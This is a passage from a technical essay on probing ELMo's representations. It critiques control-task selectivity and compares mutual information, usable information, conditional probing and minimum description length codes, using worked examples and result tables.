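With $g = 0.13$, the linear probe recognises about 60% of tokens on layer 2 and 72% on Proj0. The difference is real, but a probe on layer 2 could still use word identity for most tokens.

### Being able to use identity and actually using it

We can't conclude that layer 2 must replace something without knowing that the tagging probe on Proj0 depends on word identity, and the control accuracies alone don't show that it does.

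One reason to doubt it is that Proj0's input is ELMo's trained layer 0, in which words with similar spellings and uses already have related vectors. A probe on Proj0 can therefore learn that a whole region of the space contains, say, plural nouns, rather than learning the labels of "lives", "boys" and "goats" separately, as it would have to if the labels were random.

Selectivity itself provides a way to check this, because it has an exact interpretation in terms of tokens. For each token, compare the tagging probe with the probe of the same kind that learned the random labels. Then

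$$S = P(\text{tag right, random label wrong}) - P(\text{tag wrong, random label right}).$$

The linear probe on Proj0 mistags 3.7% of tokens, so the control probe, which is trained on random word labels, can be the only one that is right on at most 3.7% of tokens. Selectivity is the share of tokens that only the tagging probe gets right minus the share that only the control probe gets right. Because selectivity on Proj0 is 20.6 points, only the tagging probe is right on between 20.6% and 24.3% of tokens. On layer 2, that share is between 31.4% and 34.8%.

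This is a problem for Hewitt and Liang's inference. If tagging a word correctly without being able to memorise its random label were a sign of emergent properties in the contextual layers, Proj0 would have such properties too, even though its contextual layer is untrained. Proj0's only sources of information are the trained word vectors and the neighbouring words that the random weights pass along. Layer 2 has the same two sources, so they might also account for the additional tokens.

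Two layers can also have the same overall accuracy but tag different tokens correctly. For example, layer 2 could be better on ambiguous words and worse on rare ones. Hewitt and Liang's error analysis compares linear probes with MLPs and doesn't break down the errors by representation, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

### Blurring words that share a tag

A layer can also become more selective by discarding information. Suppose we give "nine" and "ten" the same layer 0 vector and then run the untrained LSTM. Both words are almost always cardinal numbers, so tagging accuracy hardly drops. But if the control task assigns them different labels, the probe can no longer get both right. Control accuracy falls and selectivity rises, although the altered vectors contain no new information about tags.

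They can't contain any. Pimentel and colleagues base much of their analysis on the data-processing inequality, which states that transforming a variable can't increase its information about something else:

$$I(T;R) \ge I(T;f(R)).$$

Here $T$ is the tag, $R$ is the representation and $f$ is any function of $R$. This rule doesn't hold for selectivity, which can rise considerably when $f$ merges words with the same tag.

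The merging wouldn't have to be extensive. If two equally common words have different random labels and become indistinguishable, a probe that used to label both correctly will get half of their tokens wrong. If such pairs made up 21% of all tokens, merging them would lower control accuracy by 10.5 points, the whole difference between Proj0 and layer 2. In practice a layer would probably move similar words closer together without merging them completely, but this could affect a linear probe in much the same way.

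The gap has at least two possible explanations. Layer 2 may have lost mainly the distinctions that tagging doesn't need, while keeping the information about word classes from layer 0. Or it may have lost some distinctions that do help with tagging, but gained contextual information that makes up for the loss. Hewitt and Liang's conclusion fits the second explanation, but the selectivity gap is compatible with both.

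If the blurring explanation is right, ELMo's training still reorganised the vectors around something close to part of speech, even if it added no information about any token's tag. It brought words of the same category closer together than words of different categories. Blurring words without regard to their tags would make "nine" as hard to distinguish from "eat" as from "ten", and tagging accuracy would fall unless something else compensated.

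The control probe's mistakes could help distinguish the explanations. If layer 2 makes words with the same tag harder to tell apart, the probe should often give "nine" the random label that belongs to "ten", and rarely the one that belongs to "eat". If layer 2 loses information about word identity more generally, the mistakes should cross grammatical categories more often. This test would only require breaking down the existing probes' errors.

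### Points of selectivity are not points of grammatical information

The 10.5 points from the control task mean that the probe learned the *random* labels of about 4,200 more tokens from Proj0 than from layer 2. They don't measure how many tags layer 2 gets right that Proj0 gets wrong. The only direct comparison of the two on part of speech is the tagging difference of 0.3 points, which is 35 times smaller.

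A layer can have zero or negative selectivity and still contain information about the property being probed. In Voita and Titov's rerun, the MLP-2 probe had a selectivity of −2.6 points on layer 0 (93.7% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging minus 96.3% on the control task), although layer 0 does contain information about parts of speech. Its selectivity is negative because the control task gives each word type a single label, which a context-free vector is enough to predict, while some of the real tags depend on context. Any representation that identifies words perfectly but ignores context will tend to have negative selectivity when the probe is flexible enough.

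Pimentel and colleagues interpret the comparison of layer 2 with its baseline differently. They advise using the best available probe, so they take the linear probe's better performance on layer 2 to show only that part-of-speech information may be more accessible there, not that the baseline lacks it. They mistakenly describe the baseline as layer 0, which would make it context-free, but the distinction between accessible and present information also applies to Proj0.

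The accuracies fit their interpretation. Replacing the linear probe with MLP-1 improves tagging by 0.8 points on Proj0, 0.4 points on layer 2 and 0.1 points on layer 1, so Proj0 contains some information that the linear probe couldn't extract. The trained layers may contribute by making such information easy to read, which is what many researchers who use simple probes are looking for. But the evidence that *tags* are easier to read from layer 2 is the 0.3-point difference in accuracy. Most of the selectivity gap reflects how easily a probe can learn arbitrary labels for words.

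### Does layer 1 or layer 2 represent part of speech better?

Several earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang propose that this might be because probes can identify words more easily from layer 1, even if it is no better at representing parts of speech themselves. Layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, and a word's identity is a useful clue to its tag, especially in combination with other clues.

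Their results are consistent with this. With the linear probe, accuracy is higher on layer 1 than on layer 2, by 6.0 points on the control task and 0.6 points on tagging. They claim less here than they do about Proj0, writing in the blog post that the result doesn't confirm their hypothesis and "merely reopens the question".

That caution is justified, because the hypothesis needs more than a difference in control accuracy. Easier access to word identity must also improve tagging by enough to explain layer 1's lead. If every point of control accuracy were worth the same amount of tagging accuracy, that amount would have to be

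$$\frac{0.6}{6.0} = 0.1 \text{ points.}$$

Under this assumption, Proj0's better access to word identity would give it an advantage of about 1.05 points over layer 2 and 0.45 points over layer 1. Since Proj0 trails layer 2 by 0.3 points and layer 1 by 0.9, everything else in each trained layer would have to be worth 1.35 points. This is possible, and it would mean that the two layers are equally good apart from word identity. But the experiment does not measure what a point of control accuracy is worth. A value smaller than the one assumed would put layer 1 ahead, and a larger one would favour layer 2.

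Proj0 also shows that access to word identity can't be the main influence on tagging accuracy. With the linear probe, it has the highest control accuracy of the three representations and the lowest tagging accuracy.

To settle the question, researchers need to give the probe the word's identity in every condition, so that no layer benefits from making that identity easier to find. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues later did this in *Conditional probing* (2021) by adding layer 0 to the probe's input. Layer 1 still led, but by a smaller margin.

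### Dependency edges separate the layers without selectivity

Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison on dependency edge prediction. This is a useful check because it is much harder to predict a word's grammatical parent than its tag from the word type alone. "Nine" is nearly always a number, but its parent may be the next word in one sentence and several words away in another. The vectors therefore have to carry information about the rest of the sentence.

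| Probe | Representation | Dependency edges | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Proj0 | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| Bilinear | Layer 1 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| Bilinear | Layer 2 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP-1 | Proj0 | 86.5 | 95.5 | −9.0 |
| MLP-1 | Layer 1 | 92.5 | 93.5 | −1.0 |
| MLP-1 | Layer 2 | 89.5 | 88.1 | 1.4 |

With the bilinear probe, layer 2 is 4.6 points more accurate than Proj0, and layer 1 is 9.8 points more accurate than Proj0. The bilinear probe makes 23% fewer errors on layer 2 than on Proj0, compared with 8% fewer for the linear probe at tagging. With MLP-1, layer 2's lead over Proj0 shrinks to 3.0 points.

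These differences are much larger than the variation visible elsewhere in the paper. Hewitt and Liang report the bilinear probe on layer 1 twice with default settings, once at 89.0% and once at 89.7%, without explaining the discrepancy. If it reflects ordinary variation between training runs, a 0.7-point lead would be unconvincing, but a 4.6-point lead would still be substantial.

Training above layer 0 made grammatical information easier to read from layer 2, and accuracy alone shows this. The selectivity gap between layer 2 and Proj0 is 10.5 points for dependency edges with the bilinear probe, almost the same as the 10.8 for tagging. But for dependency edges, 4.6 of those points come from layer 2's higher accuracy on the real task.

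This makes it more plausible that layer 2 also contributes to part of speech, since a word's part of speech helps predict its dependency edges. For example, a probe can use the fact that a word is a determiner to predict that its parent is a noun. But the evidence is indirect, because layer 2 could help with dependency edges by representing how phrases fit together and still add nothing to what Proj0 provides about tags.

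Voita and Titov found trained and random networks easy to tell apart on other tasks that depend on context. They used the same kind of baseline as Tenney and colleagues, with random orthonormal matrices above layer 0. The table gives layer 2 accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Trained | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | 95.7 | 1.8 |
| Type of dependency between two words | 92.8 | 90.4 | 2.4 |
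| Semantic role of a phrase | 90.2 | 84.5 | 5.7 |
| Type of phrase | 85.1 | 77.6 | 7.5 |

Even tagging shows a difference of 1.8 points here, compared with 0.3 and −0.1 in Hewitt and Liang's experiment. The two studies used different text, ELMo releases, probes and ways of randomising the network, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Hewitt and Liang's near-tie on tagging therefore comes from one baseline and set-up, and it may not hold for other random versions of ELMo.

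In the dependency results in Hewitt and Liang's table, trained layer 1 is slightly more selective than trained layer 2 with the bilinear probe, at 6.7 points against 6.2. This contradicts their statement that layer 2 is strikingly more selective with all probes and on both tasks. Control accuracy falls by 4.7 points from layer 1 to layer 2, but accuracy on the real task falls by 5.2.

This makes it harder to explain layer 1's lead by access to word identity. For that explanation to work, each point of control accuracy would have to add about 1.1 points on dependency edges, eleven times as much as for tagging. Proj0 would then gain about 6.5 points over layer 2 from word identity alone, yet it is 4.6 points behind. The explanation could still be right if the trained layers provided other information worth about 11 points, but it is simpler to suppose that layer 1 makes syntax easier to read.

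However, control accuracy on this task measures word identity less directly. Two of the three control rules refer to the first or last word of the sentence, so the probe must also find those positions. A layer could do worse on the control task because it marks these positions less clearly.

### What the gap supports

The selectivity gap on tagging supports the claim that, for these probes, arbitrary word labels are harder to learn from ELMo's layer 2 than from Proj0, while real tags are about as easy to learn. The two representations differ in a way that tagging accuracy doesn't reveal, and the probe on layer 2 has less opportunity to succeed by memorising individual words. This is a good reason to reject the conclusion that training left layer 2 equivalent to a random network.

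The gap doesn't show that layer 2 contains more part-of-speech information than Proj0, let alone 10.8 points more. Yet researchers still interpret selectivity in roughly this way. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". By that standard, the linear probe's selectivity of 20.6 points on Proj0 would be evidence of encoding in a network with an untrained contextual layer. Proj0 could encode part of speech because it receives trained word vectors, but then high selectivity doesn't show that the contextual layers learned anything. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing results with those from probes on random representations, which helps to catch this problem.

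Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, use selectivity to compare both layers and models. They trained MLP probes with 50 hidden units on seven language models and six African languages, with a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones, peaked in the deeper ones and fell slightly at the end. They interpret this pattern as reflecting how part-of-speech information is distributed across the layers. They also conclude that AfroLM encodes a lot of this information, because it had the highest selectivity in four of the six languages.

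Their interpretation may be correct, but selectivity alone can't establish it. From ELMo's layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's selectivity rises by 5.4 points while its tagging accuracy falls by 0.6. Selectivity that rises with depth may therefore mean that tags are becoming easier to read, that individual words are becoming harder to recognise, or both. The negative selectivity that Aduah and Meyer found for Igbo is equally ambiguous, since ELMo's layer 0 has it too.

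Comparisons between models have a further problem, because these models split many words into pieces and Aduah and Meyer represent each word by its first piece. If one model splits words more finely than another, its first pieces may identify words less reliably, which would make the control task harder for reasons that have little to do with grammar. The comparison between XLM-R and AfroXLMR, a version of XLM-R trained further on African languages, should be less affected by this than the comparison with AfroLM, which was trained from scratch. In both cases, plotting tagging accuracy and control accuracy as separate curves would show which of them produced the difference in selectivity.

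## Information that is present, usable or added by a layer

Whether ELMo's layer 2 contains more part-of-speech information than Proj0 depends on what "information" means. By the standard definition from information theory, the two contain the same amount unless one of them has lost part of the sentence. Layer 2 can contain more if information counts only when a particular kind of probe can extract it, but the answer then varies with the probe. Researchers can also ask how much a layer adds for a probe that already has a simpler representation.

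### Mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If tag $t$ occurs with probability $p(t)$, the entropy of the tag in bits is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t).$$

Suppose "lives" is a verb half the time and a noun half the time. Someone who sees only this word has one bit of uncertainty about its tag. Also seeing "who" or "nine" just before it removes nearly all of that uncertainty.

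The mutual information between the tag $T$ and a representation $R$ is the average amount of uncertainty that $R$ removes:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the tag that remains for an ideal observer who knows the exact probability of each tag given any value of $R$ and has unlimited computation.

A network computes its vectors from the sentence $X$. By the data-processing inequality, the vectors can't have more mutual information with the tags than the sentence has. If the network $g$ never gives two different sentences the same vectors, some function $g^{-1}$ recovers the sentence from them. Applying the inequality twice gives

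$$I(T;X) \ge I(T;g(X)) \ge I(T;g^{-1}(g(X))) = I(T;X).$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. Pimentel and colleagues prove this for the transformer BERT and note that it holds for any network that gives each sentence a different vector, which they consider a mild condition. There are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so even vectors drawn at random would almost certainly all differ.

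The argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies to Proj0 as much as to ELMo's trained layers. It even applies to the vector of a single word, because that vector depends on the whole sentence. If neither network maps two different contexts to the same vector, layer 2 and Proj0 have exactly the same mutual information with the tags.

Pimentel and colleagues leave aside the fact that computers round numbers. In the rough model of a random LSTM described earlier, each word contributes half as much to the memory as the word after it. A word about 25 positions back would change the memory by too little to show up in a standard 32-bit number. But words that far away rarely affect a tag, so rounding hardly matters here.

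### The best probe and the encrypted document

Pimentel and colleagues advise estimating mutual information with the best available probe. But they point out that if a representation always has as much information about tags as the sentence does, a perfect probe measures only how well English sentences determine their tags, and nothing about ELMo or BERT.

Comparing the representation with a baseline doesn't solve the problem. Pimentel and colleagues define the gain of a contextual representation over a context-free one as the difference between their mutual information with the tag. If the context-free vectors identify the word type $W$, the gain is

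$$I(T;X) - I(T;W) = I(T;X \mid W),$$

which is how much the sentence reveals about the tag once the word is known. This too is a fact about the language.

Their experiments show the effect of using real, imperfect probes. They estimated the gain of multilingual BERT over fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, in 11 languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. In English, BERT gained 0.16 bits, compared with 3.61 bits of total uncertainty about the tag. The gain was positive in five languages and zero or negative in the other six, with a low of −0.13 bits in Turkish.

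The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues say some estimates were negative because it is hard to learn, from limited data, to extract from BERT's vectors what fastText provides directly. So the estimates partly measured how hard the information was to extract, even with powerful probes.

Hewitt and colleagues, who introduced conditional probing, accept the mathematics but reject mutual information as the goal. They point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable original, because an ideal observer can spend unlimited effort breaking the code. The readable version is far more useful to anyone else. They also imagine assigning a unique integer to every sentence. That integer would have as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do, but an ordinary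 classifier could make little use of it.

The encryption example comes from the theory they build on, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues developed in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Pimentel and colleagues mention this theory as a possible exception to their claim that nobody had defined ease of extraction. The two sides therefore disagree less than it may seem, since both accept that mutual information can't distinguish a good representation from a scrambled one and think researchers need a measure that can.

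### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the ideal observer with a chosen family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big].$$

Here $f[R](T)$ is the probability that probe $f$ assigns to the correct tag after reading $R$. Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in this uncertainty:

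$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

The first term on the right is the lowest loss without access to $R$. The family must include probes that ignore their input, so that access to $R$ can never raise the lowest loss. A linear probe ignores its input when its weights are zero. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

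With a restricted family of probes, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. For example, suppose a word's tag depends on two clues in the sentence, $a$ and $b$, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The word is a verb if the clues agree and a noun if they don't. A random layer passes on the clues as $(a, b)$, while a trained layer outputs $(a, b, ab)$.

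Both layers determine the tag, so each has one bit of mutual information with it. But neither clue is correlated with the tag on its own, so a linear probe on $(a, b)$ can't do better than chance and the usable information is zero. The trained layer's third number is the product of $a$ and $b$, which a linear probe can't compute. The probe can read the tag from that number, so the usable information is one bit.

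*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same definition and makes the same general point. A representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form may contain a lot of information about the label but little that is usable.

### The answer depends on the probe family

A small MLP can compute whether the two clues agree. If the family consists of MLPs instead of linear probes, the random layer also has one bit of usable information, so the trained layer's advantage disappears.

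In Hewitt and Liang's tagging results, layer 2 was slightly more accurate than Proj0 with the linear probe but not with MLP-1. This may reflect the same effect, although the differences could also be noise. A claim that layer 2 has more usable information than Proj0 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the family of probes.

Hewitt and colleagues see this as a strength. They treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how a property is encoded, for instance that a linear function can extract part of speech. They think researchers should choose the family for reasons outside the theory, and they deliberately avoid naming a correct one.

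Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, object that restricting probes to linear functions seems arbitrary. They prefer to limit the number of labelled examples, and they concede that the analysis Pimentel and colleagues published in 2020 did not properly account for this. Their measure compares two predictions that a learner makes after seeing a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ examples, one without the representation and one with it:

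$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N).$$

Each term is the learner's average loss on new examples. Unlike mutual information and usable information, the difference can be negative, because a learner with few examples may pick up patterns in the vectors that don't generalise. Under some technical conditions, the difference approaches the usable information for the learner's family of probes as $N$ grows. If the family also contains the true distribution, this limit is the mutual information.

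In each of four languages, Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to the whole treebank. Tags were much harder to learn from random word-type vectors than from fastText vectors, but with enough data the two gave nearly the same results, most clearly in English. This similarity fits the theory, since both kinds of vector identify the word. It also matches what Zhang and Bowman found for trained and random word vectors.

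On dependency labels, BERT and two related models made predictions worse when there were very few examples, while fastText still helped. So the amount of data can change which representation looks more informative. This approach still requires choosing a probe. Pimentel and Cotterell used linear probes and MLPs with up to two hidden layers, and assumed in advance that very large weights were unlikely.

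### How conditional probing works

With usable information, we can ask how much a layer adds to a baseline. The usual method probes each separately and subtracts one score from the other, but this penalises the layer for any information it has lost, even if the baseline could supply it. Conditional probing instead gives the probe both the baseline $B$, such as ELMo's layer 0, and the layer under study, $R$.

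1. Train a probe on the baseline alone. Hewitt and colleagues append a vector of zeros to keep the input the same size.
2. Train a probe from the same family on the baseline and the layer joined together.
3. Measure each probe's average loss on held-out text.
4. Subtract the second loss from the first.

The result estimates conditional usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R).$$

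The layer gets no credit for information that the probe can already read from the baseline, and no penalty for lacking it.

Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a representation that encodes the tag only where word identity doesn't determine it. As a numerical example, suppose that 10% of tokens belong to ambiguous word types with two equally likely tags, and that every other type has one tag. Suppose also that the tag has an entropy of 3.6 bits overall, and that the mix of tags is the same for ambiguous and unambiguous words. Word identity then leaves one bit of uncertainty on 10% of tokens, or 0.1 bits per token on average, so it supplies the other 3.5 bits.

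The representation gives the correct tag for each ambiguous token and is blank for all others. On its own, it supplies 3.6 bits for 10% of tokens, an average of 0.36 bits per token. Subtracting the 3.5 bits that word identity supplies gives $0.36 - 3.5 = -3.14$ bits, which makes the representation look much worse than word identity. Conditional probing gives 0.1 bits, which is all the information about the tag that word identity doesn't supply.

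In general, the conditional score minus the plain difference is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to T \mid R).$$

This is how much the baseline would add to what the probe can still read from the layer. For an ideal observer, it would be zero whenever the layer still determines the baseline, and the two methods would agree. The methods differ in practice because a layer can preserve a word's identity in a form that a linear probe can't fully use.

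### What ELMo's layers add to layer 0

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo with linear probes and layer 0 as the baseline. They used English text from the OntoNotes corpus for everything except sentiment, which they tested on movie reviews. The coarse tags are 17 word classes, and the fine tags are specific to English. Scores are in bits, and "lead" is layer 1's score minus layer 2's.

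| Property | Plain: layer 1 | Plain: layer 2 | Lead | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Fine tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

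A score of 0.20 bits means that adding the layer raises the probability the probe assigns to the correct tag by a geometric average of about 15%, since $2^{0.2} \approx 1.15$. Both contextual layers therefore add a useful amount of information to layer 0.

Layer 1 still outperforms layer 2 on part of speech after conditioning on layer 0, but its lead shrinks by half for coarse tags and by about three quarters for fine tags. The remaining lead corresponds to a difference of roughly 1% in the probability of the correct tag. This largely supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that layer 1 had looked better at part of speech mainly because probes could identify words more easily from it. The exact reductions are uncertain because the scores are rounded to two decimals, so a lead of 0.01 bits could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02.

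For dependency labels, layer 1's lead falls by only about a quarter, from 0.18 to 0.13 bits, so easier access to the word explains little of it.

The table also shows how much a linear probe would gain from having layer 0 alongside each contextual layer. For both sets of tags, the conditional score exceeds the plain one by 0.04 bits on layer 2 but only 0.01 or 0.02 bits on layer 1. Layer 2 has therefore lost, or made harder to read, some word-level information that helps with tagging, but it has gained about 0.20 bits that layer 0 doesn't provide. The selectivity results could not show whether layer 2 had blurred only distinctions that tagging doesn't need, and these figures suggest that it also blurred some useful ones but compensated with information from context.

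The sentiment scores for layer 1 roughly indicate the measurement error. The conditional score is 0.01 bits lower than the plain one, which is theoretically impossible for the best probes in the family. The part-of-speech estimates may be more precise, since they use a label for every word rather than one per sentence, but differences of 0.01 bits still call for caution.

Hewitt and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 contextual layers. With plain subtraction, part-of-speech information appeared to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in RoBERTa's input layer decayed, while the information that context added stayed readable much deeper into the network. Conditioning also narrowed the differences between layers for dependency labels, but did not change the results for named entities and sentiment.

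### What a positive conditional score can mean

A positive score doesn't prove that the layer contains information missing from the baseline. In the example with two clues, adding $ab$ to a baseline of $(a, b)$ gives a linear probe a full bit, although $ab$ can be computed from $a$ and $b$. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) prove in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* that this can happen even with unlimited data. This is intended when the goal is to measure usable information, since making information readable counts as adding it. It is a problem only if researchers take the score as evidence of new information in Shannon's sense.

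A score can also be positive because the baseline probe was badly trained. Liang and colleagues studied vision models whose internal routing signals seemed to help a probe predict when the model was right. They replaced the correctness labels with artificial ones that depended only on the model's confidence, so the routing signals could add no information beyond confidence. An MLP probe still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 tests, while a linear probe showed none.

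Training kept the version of the MLP with the highest validation accuracy, but the comparison used the probe's loss. This tended to stop the baseline probe too early. In a follow-up with 120 tests, keeping the version with the lowest validation loss reduced the number of false gains from 50 to zero. But the corrected comparison missed a real signal of about 0.007 bits in all 20 trials in each of two settings, so it could not rule out small effects.

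This fault is unlikely to explain the ELMo results, because Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes and adjusted the learning rate according to the validation loss.

Conditional scores also depend on how much there is to add. In Garg's simulated meta-analyses, both the conditional gain and the largest possible gain were roughly half as large on noisier data, so the model recovered nearly the same share of the possible gain.

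### Conditioning on Proj0

These experiments used layer 0 as the baseline instead of Proj0. Layer 0 doesn't use context, so the 0.20 bits that layer 2 adds include everything a probe can learn from the neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM showed that some of this doesn't require training. The ELMo results therefore show what context and training contribute together.

To isolate training, researchers would have to include Proj0 in the baseline:

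$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\text{layer 2} \to T \mid \text{layer 0}, \text{Proj0}).$$

If Proj0 gives every context a different representation, the corresponding mutual information is zero, because that representation already determines the sentence. Any positive score would then measure what training had made easier for the chosen probes to extract.

Searches of arXiv found no study that conditions on an untrained contextualiser in this way, though one may exist elsewhere, such as in research on speech, vision or brain recordings. More recent work analyses trained and random networks separately. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a trained network and on randomised versions of it, then testing whether the trained network's result stands out. Applying this test to probing removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.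 A S and colleagues also probed their trained and untrained chemistry networks separately.

Scoring probes on layer 2 and Proj0 separately can miss a difference between the two representations if the probes tag different tokens correctly. A probe with access to both representations could then be more accurate than a probe on either one, and conditional probing would detect this gain.

A linear probe may improve when it gets more random features, because a second random LSTM combines the same words in new ways. The experiment would therefore need a control that measures the gain from adding another Proj0 with fresh random weights and as many outputs as layer 2. If adding layer 2 gave a clearly larger gain over several random draws, that would be direct evidence that training had made part-of-speech information more usable.

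## Description length: counting the effort behind an accuracy

Two probes can reach almost the same accuracy even if one needed far more labelled examples or far more weights. Voita and Titov proposed a measure that includes this effort. It is the number of bits needed to send the correct tags to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

The measure applies the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) formulates the principle broadly, saying that the best explanation of a data set is the one that gives the shortest description of it.

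### Sending the tags

Suppose a sender has the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a text and the correct tags $y_1, \dots, y_n$, while a receiver has only the vectors. If both have the same trained probe, the sender can use short codewords for tags that the probe considers likely and long ones for the rest. The best such code has the length

$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Encoding a tag takes one bit if the probe gives it a probability of 1/2, and three bits if the probability is 1/8. The total over all tags is the probe's ordinary training loss, measured in bits, so a better probe gives a shorter message. Without a probe, encoding one of $K$ equally likely tags takes $\log_2 K$ bits, or about 5.5 bits with 45 tags.

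But the receiver doesn't have the probe and can't train it without the tags, so the sender has to transmit the probe too. Voita and Titov use two methods, the variational code, which transmits the probe directly, and the online code, which does so indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes these as the two standard methods for neural networks.

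### The online code

With the online code, nobody sends the probe's weights. The sender and receiver agree in advance on its architecture, random seed and training procedure, and then proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ tags at $\log_2 K$ bits each.
2. Both sides train a probe on those tags. Their probes are identical because they used the same data, seed and procedure.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block.
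4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the tags.

If $\theta_i$ are the weights learned from the first $t_i$ examples, and the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 labels of four kinds, and the sender transmits the first 100 at 2 bits each. A probe on a trained layer learns the pattern from those 100 and needs 0.2 bits for each of the remaining 900. A probe on a random layer needs 0.8 bits for each of the next 400 labels and 0.25 bits for each of the last 500.

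| Labels | Trained layer | Random layer |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Next 400 | 80 bits | 320 bits |
| Last 500 | 100 bits | 125 bits |
| Total | 380 bits | 645 bits |

By the last block, the two probes are almost equally good. They use 0.2 and 0.25 bits per label, which correspond to typical probabilities of 87% and 84% for the correct label. But the random layer's message is 70% longer overall, and 240 of its 265 extra bits come from the middle block, when its probe was still learning.

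Voita and Titov estimate the description length of the probe itself by subtracting the final probe's total loss on all the data from the online codelength. If the final probes in the example had an average loss of 0.2 bits per label for the trained layer and 0.25 for the random one, the estimates for the 1,000 labels would be 180 and 395 bits.

### The variational code

With the variational code, the sender transmits the probe's weights and then the tags. Sending every weight to many decimal places would be wasteful, because small changes to most weights hardly affect the predictions. The variational code therefore replaces each weight with a probability distribution. Write $\alpha$ for the distribution over weights that both sides agree on in advance, and $\beta$ for the one the sender chooses after seeing the tags. Then

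$$L^{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[L_{p_\theta}\big].$$

The first term is the code length of the probe, which grows as $\beta$ moves away from $\alpha$ or becomes more precise. The second is the expected code length of the tags, where $L_{p_\theta}$ is $L_p$ from above for a probe with weights $\theta$.

If $\alpha$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 2.8 bits to encode. Specifying the same weight ten times more precisely, with a standard deviation of 0.01, takes 6.1 bits. A weight whose distribution stays equal to $\alpha$ takes no bits.

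Training minimises the whole sum, so a weight moves away from $\alpha$ only if the move saves more bits on the tags than it adds to the description of the weights. Voita and Titov used a version by Louizos, Ullrich and Welling that favours weights of zero, so training also removes unnecessary neurons.

In theory the two codes approximate the same quantity. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, note that description length is equivalent to the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a probe assigns to all the tags when averaged over its possible weights. The evidence can be split into one prediction per tag, each using the tags before it:

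$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_{1:i}, y_{1:i-1}).$$

The right-hand side is an ideal online code with blocks of one tag. The variational code equals the left-hand side plus a penalty for any difference between $\beta$ and the exact posterior over the weights. In practice, online codes use large blocks and a single trained probe instead of an average, and variational codes use a simplified $\beta$, so the two can still give different lengths.

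### Real tags and arbitrary labels

Voita and Titov first measured how many bits it takes to send real tags and control labels to a receiver who has the vectors from one of ELMo's layers. They used the MLP-2 probe, with 1,000 units per hidden layer, on the 950,028 training tokens of the Penn Treebank. Codelengths are in kilobits (kbits), and sending the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kbits.

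| Layer | Labels | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tags | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Control | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Tags | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
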